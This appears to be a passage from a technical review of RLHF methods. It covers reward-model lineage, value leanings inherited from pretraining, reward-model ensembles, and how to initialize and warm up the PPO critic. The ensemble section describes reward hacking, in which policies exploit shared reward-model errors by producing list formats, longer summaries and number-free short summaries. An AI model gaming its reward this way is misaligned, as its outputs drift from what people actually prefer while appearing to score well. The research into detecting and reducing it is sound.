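Reward models started from Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark and picked better answers, but the policies trained with them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Reward models started from Tulu SFT gave gains of 5.4 to 6.3 points when their training data included the Tulu pairs. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage, accuracy above a modest level hardly affected the policy's performance. A Tulu reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 still produced a policy that averaged 60.2.

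The Tulu and Llama Instruct lineages are closely related, since both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates the code. Their result therefore provides no direct evidence about more distant pairings, such as a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

It is unclear why the mismatch hurts. PPO can push the policy towards answers unlike any of the 16 it would have written at the start, and a reward model from another branch may score those less reliably. A difference in score scale could also contribute by changing the balance between reward and KL penalty. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the mismatched runs with a penalty coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which rules out a modest difference in scale as the cause but not a large one. If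 the critic started from the reward model, as it often does, the comparison changed both the critic and the reward model.

The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and three mismatched reward models, but the gap is several times larger than the spread among the matched runs. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own checkpoint instead of using the finished reward model.

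Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to favour text from their own model family. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The bias remained when the comparison included only reward models trained on the same preference data.

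### Values that come with the checkpoint

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether reward models also inherit something like values. They used exhaustive token search, which Christian and others had introduced a year earlier. In this method, the reward model scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty, and researchers can compare the rankings from different reward models even when their scores have different scales.

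The earlier study applied the method to ten reward models and found that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to variants of "Freedom".

To measure such differences systematically, Christian and colleagues used word lists compiled and validated by psychologists. One list covers agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and includes words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The original lists contain word stems, which Christian and colleagues expanded by hand to 963 words because automatic expansion would have counted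 "winter" as a form of "win".

They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, all from the leaderboard of the first RewardBench. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is important because a reward model that gave high scores to words like "love" in any context would rank them high for both kinds of question.

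The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks are normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group is higher than a random result from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma reward models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama reward models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

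A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher both times, which suggests a general tendency to score those words high or low rather than a judgement about what is good.

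The comparison of existing reward models is also confounded by size, because three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size, gave each noun as an answer. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions of both models showed the same pattern, so the companies' later fine-tuning cannot be the only cause.

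They also compared the two language models through a hypothetical reward. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

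The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. Up to that constant, the log ratio between two language models is thus the reward that would turn one into the other. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever write swamp the raw ratio. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ in one model and $10^{-12}$ in the other has a log ratio of 6.9. So Christian and colleagues weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

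$$s = \tfrac12 (p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

with $p$ from Gemma and $q$ from Llama. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score recovered all ten.

On the question of the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the difference is present across both families. The gap mostly grew with model size, but this growth is hard to interpret. If larger models concentrate more probability on a single answer, the weighted score rises even when the underlying leaning is no stronger. All 21 pairings also used only this one question.

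### Does preference training remove the difference?

To isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models with the same data and settings, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the other from Gemma 2 2B Instruct. They used a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs and subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each.

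On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama reward model did the opposite, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy". The ranks then settled, and the remaining gap lasted until training ended at step 9,578.

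More data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, whichever dataset it came from. Christian and colleagues estimate that it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate the difference. That estimate did not hold for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its gap with Llama's did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

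Two reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues trained in 2024 on more than 630,000 pairs, one starting from Gemma and one from Llama, also showed a striking gap. Their method keeps the original vocabulary layer and adds a regulariser, an extra loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The method may well preserve the network's leanings too, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few to close the gap in ordinary reward-model training.

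The training method may have helped the differences persist in the controlled runs as well. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their learning rate was a twentieth of the one they used to teach Gemma the ten authority words. Full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate might remove more of the gap with the same data. They also fixed the random seeds, so the experiment does not measure how much the gap varies from run to run.

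It is also unclear how much these findings matter for a finished chatbot. Reward models normally score whole answers, so a single word is an unusual input. The earlier study did find similar patterns in near-optimal answers of two and nine tokens, but those came from an automated search and were not ordinary text. The controlled training covered only agency and communion, with networks of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Most importantly, Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards. When two full answers differ in accuracy or clarity, a slight preference for one kind of word may not change which scores higher.

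The evidence that pretraining is the source is also indirect, because no experiment in this work changed the pretraining and measured the effect on the reward model. The controlled runs began from instruction-tuned checkpoints, and Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training data.

### Why reward models from one checkpoint err together

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues varied the pretraining, but only its random seed. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed set the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

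On held-out comparisons the 25 were nearly interchangeable. For Reddit summaries, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged when they had to choose the best of 64 new summaries:

| Size | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% |
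| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Chance agreement would be 1.6%, so even reward models from different pretraining runs have much in common. Those from the same run also share mistakes. A reward model that picks the best of 64 summaries is partly selecting for its own overestimates. At 3 billion parameters, the reward model that made the choice gave a random summary 0.67 on average and the chosen one 2.88. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and those from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. Using a scorer with a different fine-tuning seed therefore removed about 11% of the apparent gain, while using one with a different pretraining seed removed about 24%.

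The choice of checkpoint affects evaluation as well as training. In its 2022 work, Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its preference data, used one for reinforcement learning and measured the result with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this comparison may have understated how much the policy exploited errors in the reward (reward hacking), because the two reward models shared their pretraining.

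Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble should reduce such errors, but the models first need a common zero point for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another. The median or minimum of their scores would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps them centred near zero.

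One study compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed. At 3 billion parameters, the summary with the highest mean ensemble score out of 64 beat an ordinary SFT summary 90.0% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3% with only different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. On a helpful dialogue task with 32 candidate answers, the corresponding figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The study used a larger T5 reward model to judge the outputs.

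PPO's results depended more on size. The table gives the judge's average score for summaries after training with the weakest KL penalty, again using the ensemble's mean as the reward.

| Size of each reward model | Single | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

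With a single 220-million-parameter reward model, the policy ended up worse than under the heaviest penalty, where it barely moved from its SFT start and scored about −0.97. Ensembles made this drop smaller, and using different pretraining seeds clearly helped at the two smaller sizes. At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble earned the same reward with this penalty, although Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining seeds gave the better balance between reward and drift across their experiments.

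The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on that data. Its ratings also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking than the first judge's. In best-of-32 dialogue, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data were in list format. After PPO with 770-million-parameter reward models, the share was around 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Under the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policies learned to write short summaries with few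 numbers, which leave less room for error.

These shared errors probably come partly from the preference data, which was the same for all members. Preferred summaries in the human data were slightly longer than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning amplified the difference. It could also amplify a bias inherited from the pretrained checkpoint, which is a reason to take the findings of Christian and colleagues seriously even though the effect they found is modest. Several networks can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence.

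Most later work on ensembles has tried to reduce the computing resources they need. One approach trains small LoRA additions on a single shared checkpoint, and another averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretraining helped most in their tests, and they point out that both approaches vary only the fine-tuning.

Mixing model families should add more diversity than changing the seed, since Llama and Gemma reward models differ in systematic ways. But averaging their scores would produce a compromise between their biases, which may not match what people prefer. Different tokenizers also complicate the code, and the PPO results of Malik and colleagues suggest that reward models from outside the policy's lineage could give poor training signals. For a developer who can use only one reward model during training, those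 results favour starting it from the policy's own SFT checkpoint and keeping a reward model from another family to check the policy's answers for errors the first one misses.

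## Should the critic start from the reward model or from the policy?

When the reward model is trained from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, the two have closely related weights, and a developer can copy either for the critic. The reward model already has a scalar head, while the checkpoint the policy starts from needs a new one. OpenAI's early RLHF projects copied the reward model, while recent projects that train a critic on verifier rewards usually copy the policy's checkpoint. The experiments behind these choices seem to contradict each other, but they used answers of very different lengths and different sources of reward.

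### What the reward model offers

Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network so that its updates could not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The reward model was an obvious source of starting weights for the critic. It was the same size as the policy, and it already scored a post and its summary on the scale the critic would have to predict. It had also learned from human comparisons what makes one summary better than another.

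A critic copied from the SFT checkpoint has to learn both the reward model's scale and its criteria during reinforcement learning. If ordinary answers score about 3 and the new head starts near zero, the critic's first predictions are about 3 too low at every token. Huang and colleagues also start the critic from a copy of the reward model. Citing earlier work, they write that this can greatly improve the first gradients the policy receives and reduce its drift over training.

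### What the reward model has not learned

A reward model learns only from its output at the end-of-text token, whereas a critic has to predict the return before every token. The last prediction PPO needs from the critic is the one just before the end-of-text token, because the answer is over once that token is in place. A critic copied from the reward model therefore starts with no direct training at any of the positions where PPO uses its predictions.

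*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a second mismatch, which is that the right prediction for a critic depends on the current policy, while a reward model's score does not. For example, the first half of a correct proof has a high value if the policy can usually finish such proofs and a low value if it can't, but a reward model's score is the same in both cases. A copy of the policy's checkpoint at least contains information about how the policy is likely to continue, although it hasn't been trained to predict reward from that information.

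In the summary that Huang and colleagues logged, the reward model's untrained outputs were mostly far below the final score of 0.65. They wouldn't matter much if they were close to that score or scattered around it. All were below −4 for the first six tokens, and for the closing words "leave me alone?" they were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24. The first six make some sense as scores for the text so far, since a summary that stopped there would be bad, but as predictions of the final score they were about 5 to 8 points too low.

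### Two early comparisons

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this choice with a 7-billion-parameter policy on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their standard critic started as a copy of the reward model. They compared it with a critic that started as a copy of the SFT checkpoint with a randomly initialized head, and with one they trained on value prediction alone until its loss approached zero, before updating the policy.

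Critics started from the reward model and from the SFT model converged to similar results and differed only in their early stability. Zheng and colleagues concluded that either network can learn to predict returns during PPO. They found training more stable when the critic was pretrained first, and recommended this pretraining as a general replacement for learning-rate warm-up, the practice of starting with small updates. Their final recipe still starts the critic from the reward model, then pretrains it. Initialization mattered far more for the policy, whose language ability deteriorated severely when they skipped SFT.

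Zheng and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on a subset of their Chinese data and stopped training once the curves were informative enough, rather than continuing to the best possible result. Their test would have shown a large difference between the two starting points, but it could easily have missed a small one.

The InternLM2 team, which released a series of open language models in 2024, did find a difference between a critic copied from the reward model, without its linear head, and one copied from the SFT checkpoint. The critic copied from the reward model had larger losses for the first few iterations of PPO, but after about 20 iterations its losses were consistently lower and the policy earned more reward. The team suggests that the early losses reflect the difference between scoring answers and predicting returns, and that the later gain arises because the reward model has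 better learned the criteria for judging answers.

The InternLM2 critic didn't inherit the reward model's head, so starting with the right output scale can't explain its advantage. The benefit must have come from the trunk, which had learned from up to 2.4 million preference pairs. However, the evidence covers only training loss and reward, and a higher score from a reward model doesn't guarantee better answers. The final recipe also trained the critic for 50 iterations with the policy frozen, to keep the critic's unstable early predictions from harming the policy.

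Both teams started the critic from the reward model and trained it further before using it to update the policy. Neither found that the choice of starting model could make PPO fail.

### How low early predictions distort advantages

The failure appeared when developers applied the same recipe to long reasoning. It follows from the GAE formula, and a three-token answer is enough to show how it begins. Suppose the answer earns a reward of 0.5, there is no KL penalty, and the critic is a fresh copy of a reward model. It predicts −4 before the first token, −2 before the second and 0 before the third. The three prediction errors are 2, 2 and 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, working backwards gives

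$$\hat A_3 = 0.5, \qquad \hat A_2 = 2 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \approx 2.48, \qquad \hat A_1 = 2 + 0.95 \times 2.475 \approx 4.35.$$

If the expected reward was 0.5 throughout the answer, an accurate critic would have predicted 0.5 at every token, and all three advantages would be zero. Instead, the critic's errors give the first token nearly nine times as much credit as the last. The same calculation on the last four tokens of the logged summary, including the end-of-text token, gives advantages of about 4.9, 4.4, 2.5 and 0.4.

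The bias stays bounded as answers get longer because, with $\lambda$ at 0.95, each advantage depends mainly on the next few dozen tokens. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how steeply the critic's predictions rise over those tokens.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, measured the effect in training runs at ByteDance. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning can be thousands of tokens long. The runs used the usual RLHF settings, with a critic copied from a reward model and $\lambda$ set to 0.95. Accuracy on held-out problems fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter.

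The reward itself did not favour shorter responses, since the verifier checked only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and found that they depended strongly on position, with a larger positive bias for earlier tokens. They argue that PPO consequently favours early tokens, which shortens responses and prevents a long chain of thought.

The critic's errors shorten answers only if they favour a token that ends the answer over one that continues it. A token competes only with the other tokens that could have come at the same position, so giving them all the same undeserved bonus has no effect on average.

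With $\lambda$ below 1, errors in the critic's starting values can mislead the policy. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the critic predicts −4 at every token before the end. If the policy stops at once with a wrong answer, the end-of-text token has an advantage of $-1-(-4)=3$. If it instead writes another 100 tokens and gets the answer right, the token it chose instead of stopping has an advantage of $0.95^{100}\times(1-(-4))$, or about 0.03. PPO then pushes the policy much harder towards stopping with a wrong answer than towards continuing to the correct one.

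Changing either $\lambda$ or the critic's prediction removes the perverse incentive. With $\lambda$ at 1, the advantage would be 3 for the wrong answer and 5 for the correct one. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and a critic that predicts 0, the advantages would be −1 and about 0.006, so the signal for the correct answer would be faint but have the right sign. More generally, stopping with a wrong answer can have a positive advantage only if the critic's prediction is below the worst possible reward. This is another argument for the bounded critic outputs that Qi and colleagues recommend.

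The arithmetic also matches how the failed policies behaved. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, reports that ordinary PPO produced a policy that answered questions directly, without reasoning.

### Why the critic was slow to recover

A bad start would do less damage if the critic corrected itself within a few updates. But in standard PPO, $\lambda$ also shapes the critic's own training target, which is its old prediction plus the advantage:

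$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = V(s_t) + \hat A_t.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the final reward's weight in this target shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for every token between $t$ and the end. At 0.95, the weight is about 0.006 for a token 100 tokens before the end. Nearly all of the target then consists of the critic's own later predictions, which have the same faults. Accurate predictions can still spread backwards from the end of the answer, but they move back only a few dozen tokens in each round of training, and an answer may have thousands.

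With $\lambda$ at 1, the old predictions cancel and the target is the sum of the rewards that followed, so the critic learns from the actual outcome at every token, however far away the end is. The targets are noisier, but Yuan and colleagues argue that this noise does less harm to a critic than to a policy. The critic's squared-error loss averages over many answers, and the target no longer moves whenever the critic's predictions change.

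### The two remedies in VC-PPO

Yuan and colleagues' corrected method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), still initializes the critic from a reward model but adds two steps to keep the critic's inherited errors from affecting the policy.

The first is value pretraining, their name for critic warm-up. They freeze the policy, have it generate answers, and train the critic on the actual returns, with $\lambda$ at 1. They continue until measures such as the critic's loss and explained variance look good, save the resulting checkpoint and start later runs from it. (They write that explained variance should reach a low value, which must be a slip, since higher is better.)

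The second remedy, decoupled GAE, uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. It sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, so that distant rewards reach every token, and keeps it at about 0.95 for the policy, whose updates benefit from less noise.

Decoupling can bias the policy's update when the critic is inaccurate, although Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that it adds no bias even with an arbitrary critic. Their proof correctly removes the prediction $V(s_t)$ that GAE subtracts, since subtracting it has no effect on average. But with $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's predictions at later tokens remain in the formula, and errors in them bias the update. If an arbitrary critic were harmless, a copy of the reward model would have been harmless too. Decoupling is safe only to the extent that the critic has become accurate, so it depends on the first remedy.

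Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on a few dozen examples that showed how to separate reasoning from the answer. They then trained it on past AIME competition problems and difficult problems they constructed, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. They set the KL penalty to zero, reasoning that a policy can't exploit a rule-based reward the way it can exploit a reward model.

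The table shows their results with a context of 8,000 tokens. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Codeforces tests competitive programming.

| Test | PPO | VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | VC-PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 5.6% | 29.4% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| AIME, solved at least once in 32 | 36.7% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 63.0% |
| GPQA | 38.7% | 46.9% | 48.6% | – |
| Codeforces | 7.3% | 9.9% | 11.4% | – |

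The headline claim that the two remedies raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0 compares runs with different context lengths, 8,000 tokens for the lower score and 16,000 for the higher. At 8,000 tokens, the score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%, which is still a very large gain. At 16,000, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO 38.9%, but GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, by 49.4% to 48.8%. VC-PPO therefore had a clear lead over GRPO only on the kind of problem that made up most of the training data.

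### Which remedy did the work?

A PPO run with neither value pretraining nor decoupled GAE failed, and a run with value pretraining alone did much better, which suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. The table has no run with decoupled GAE alone, so it doesn't show whether decoupled GAE could have fixed the critic by itself.

The run without decoupled GAE is also hard to interpret. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those from a separate test in which the policy's $\lambda$ was 1.0. That test varied the policy's $\lambda$ while the critic's stayed at 1:

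| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME, one attempt | AIME, solved at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 70.0% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% | 66.7% |

"Without decoupled GAE" therefore seems to mean that the policy and the critic both used a $\lambda$ of 1.0, rather than PPO's usual 0.95. If so, the 12.5-point gap measures how much the policy gains from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1, not how much the critic gains from a $\lambda$ of exactly 1.

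The *VAPO* experiments fill both gaps. They again used Qwen2.5 32B and AIME, with a critic copied from a reward model and then warmed up for 50 steps. The full method combined seven changes to PPO and scored 60, while ordinary PPO scored 5. Removing only value pretraining made the run collapse, as ordinary PPO had, and it never scored above about 11. Removing decoupled GAE instead lowered the score to 33. Yue and colleagues attribute that drop to the decay of the reward signal, so the critic's $\lambda$ was presumably below 1 in this test.

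Of the seven changes in VAPO, value pretraining made the largest difference. This is consistent with how little the outcome directly affects the training of early tokens. VAPO trains the policy with $\lambda = 1-20/l$, where $l$ is the length of the answer, so an answer of 5,000 tokens has a $\lambda$ of 0.996. Over the whole answer, the weights shrink to about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the outcome affects the first token almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

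Yuan and colleagues also have more direct evidence for their diagnosis. After value pretraining, the output length no longer collapsed. They present this result and a new plot of advantages by position as signs that the critic now matched the policy.

They also compared critics trained for different numbers of steps before the policy began to learn. They measured the policy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so these scores are lower than those of the finished runs.

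| Test | 50 steps of value pretraining | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6% | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| AIME, solved at least once in 32 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| GPQA | 43.9% | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces | 7.7% | 8.6% | 8.9% |

Yuan and colleagues recommend 100 steps and suggest that the critic may overfit beyond that. Scores improve from 50 to 100 steps in every row, but the evidence for overfitting is much weaker. Between 100 and 150 steps, only the first row falls by more than a tenth of a point, and a year's AIME has only 30 problems. We also can't tell from a single early snapshot whether the gap would have lasted.

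During value pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the critic finding the right range of values and the slow phase as learning which tokens improve the chance of success. This would explain why 50 steps were not enough. Moving every prediction from around −4 to between −1 and +1 is easy, but learning to tell a promising line of reasoning from a hopeless one takes longer. A critic copied from the policy instead of a reward model also has to learn both.

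### Why the same start worked elsewhere

The VC-PPO result doesn't mean that earlier projects were wrong to copy the reward model, and that start did better in one experiment with verifier rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's models of that name, compares two critics for training on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. One was copied from a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the other from the DPO checkpoint from which the policy started. Across a range of KL penalties, both starts could improve on the DPO model, but the critic copied from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher averages over all the benchmarks.

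| Work | Answers | Reward | KL coefficient | Result for the critic's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chat replies | Reward model | 0.05 | Similar results from either start |
| InternLM2 | Chat replies | Reward model | 0.01 | Reward model better after about 20 iterations |
| *Tulu 3* | Short maths solutions | Verifier | 0.001 to 0.1 | Reward model better than DPO checkpoint |
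| Yuan and colleagues | Long reasoning | Verifier | 0 | Reward model failed without warm-up |

Answer length is probably the most important difference. In a short summary, the critic has few positions to correct, and a useful share of the last prediction error still reaches the first token even with $\lambda$ at 0.95. InternLM2's chat replies were longer, but its developers set $\lambda$ to 0.99, so a token 300 places from the end still receives about 5% of the final error. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, it would receive about 0.00002%.

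The source of the reward determines what happens to a policy that stops too soon. A reward model normally gives a truncated reply a low score, which penalizes stopping early. A verifier gives −1 to any wrong answer, whether it is one line or ten pages of careful reasoning. On hard problems, where most attempts fail anyway, stopping early therefore lowers the average reward only slightly at first. The range of rewards also differs. An output of −5 is a plausible score from many reward models, but it can't be the average of rewards that are all −1 or +1.

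A KL penalty helps by lowering the reward for ending an answer where the reference model would have continued, but it probably would not have prevented the collapse alone. Suppose the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for that token is about 0.31, roughly a tenth of the undeserved advantage of 3 in the example of early stopping.

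These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has separated them. *Tulu 3* is the hardest case to explain because it combined a verifier with a reward-model start and got good results. Its solutions were short, and its training code subtracted 10 points from any answer that reached the length limit without an end-of-text token, so a push towards finishing did no obvious harm. It also compared a network that had a trained head with one that needed a new head. Warm-up might have removed the difference in results.

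For long reasoning, the evidence shows that starting the critic from the reward model is dangerous without warm-up, but not that starting from the policy is better when both get the same warm-up. Yuan and colleagues and the VAPO team started from a reward model in every run they describe, and their critics eventually worked well.

### Why verifier rewards favour the policy's checkpoint

When a rule or test supplies the reward, a project may have no reward model. Starting the critic from one then requires collecting preference data and training a reward model solely for that purpose. For the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model, training the reward model took 9 hours on 8 GPUs and the final reinforcement learning run took 65 hours on 8 GPUs. The reward model therefore added about 14% to the GPU time of that run, not counting the work of collecting the data. The Tulu team already had preference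 data from an earlier stage of training, but a project that trains directly from a base checkpoint may have none.

A general reward model has also learned less that is useful for the critic's new task. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) explains that with a verifier that gives 1 or 0 and a $\lambda$ of 1, the critic's correct prediction at every token is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. Having learned human preferences for clear or polite answers does little to help the critic predict that probability. Knowledge of mathematics helps more, and a critic initialized from the policy's checkpoint starts with as much of it as the policy has.

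Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, showed that starting the critic from the same checkpoint as the policy can work even for long reasoning. They copied both from Qwen2.5 base checkpoints with 7 and 32 billion parameters and gave the critic a randomly initialized head. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Answers grew longer during training instead of collapsing, and accuracy also rose. Smaller models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also improved steadily.

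Hu and colleagues' setup differed from the failed runs in more than the critic's starting point. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for both the policy and the critic, so the critic's early errors added noise to the policy updates but no bias. They also made 12 critic updates for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate, which helped the critic learn quickly. Each policy update used 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 problems, which averaged out some of the noise. A critic copied from a reward model might also have worked under these conditions.

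Warm-up can still help despite their success. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, using $\lambda = 1.0$ for the policy did clearly worse than using 0.95 or 0.99. A developer who wants the less noisy updates that come with a lower $\lambda$ needs a critic with reliable predictions, whichever checkpoint it started from.

Later projects with other kinds of model have also started the critic from the same checkpoint as the policy. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) describes PPO on a model that reasons about images. The policy and the critic both start from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on example reasoning, and training was stable without a KL penalty. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), the critic starts from the same base model as the policy, with its own LoRA adapters and scalar head. The experiments replace a correctness reward with one that also accounts for how easily people can verify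 an answer. The critic's starting weights stay the same, and it learns the new returns. If the critic had been copied from a reward model, it would have been unclear whether the old reward model still suited the new reward.

Shen and colleagues likewise put a new head on a language model, but add both remedies from VC-PPO. They have used this recipe on models with up to 397 billion parameters.

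## How long should the critic train before the policy does?

Whichever checkpoint the critic starts from, a developer has to decide how long to train it before its predictions affect the policy. Recent projects have trained the critic on anywhere from about a thousand answers to nearly two million before that point. Differences in how heavily each project's policy update relies on the critic can explain much of that range.

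### The warm-up procedure

Critic warm-up is the ordinary training loop with the policy update switched off. The frozen policy writes answers to training prompts, and the critic's weights change to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big(V(s_{i,t})-R_i\big)^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the final reward of answer $i$ and $N$ is the total number of tokens. With $\lambda$ at 1 and no KL penalty, every token in an answer has the same target. A sound opening step in a failed answer therefore has the target of a failure. This does no lasting harm, because similar openings also occur in answers that succeed, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average reward.

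Since the policy doesn't change, developers can either sample new answers at every step or store a large set and reuse it. Shen and colleagues store the answers and make two passes over them, raising the learning rate to $10^{-5}$ over the first 3% of training and then lowering it to half that. With either method, developers stop training when the loss and the explained variance level off, then save the critic for reinforcement learning.

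### What the critic learns first

Loss and explained variance measure different kinds of progress. Suppose the policy solves half of its prompts 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 or 0. Three simple critics would score as follows on their predictions before the first token of an answer.

| Critic's prediction | Mean squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
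| 0 for every prompt | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every prompt | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 for easy prompts, 0.2 for hard ones | 0.16 | 0.36 |

When the critic learns the scale of the returns, its error halves but its explained variance stays at zero. This is easy to learn because changing the bias of the critic's head can account for most of it. Learning to tell easy prompts from hard ones raises explained variance to 0.36. That is the most any critic can reach before the answer begins, because the remaining variation depends on tokens the policy hasn't sampled yet.

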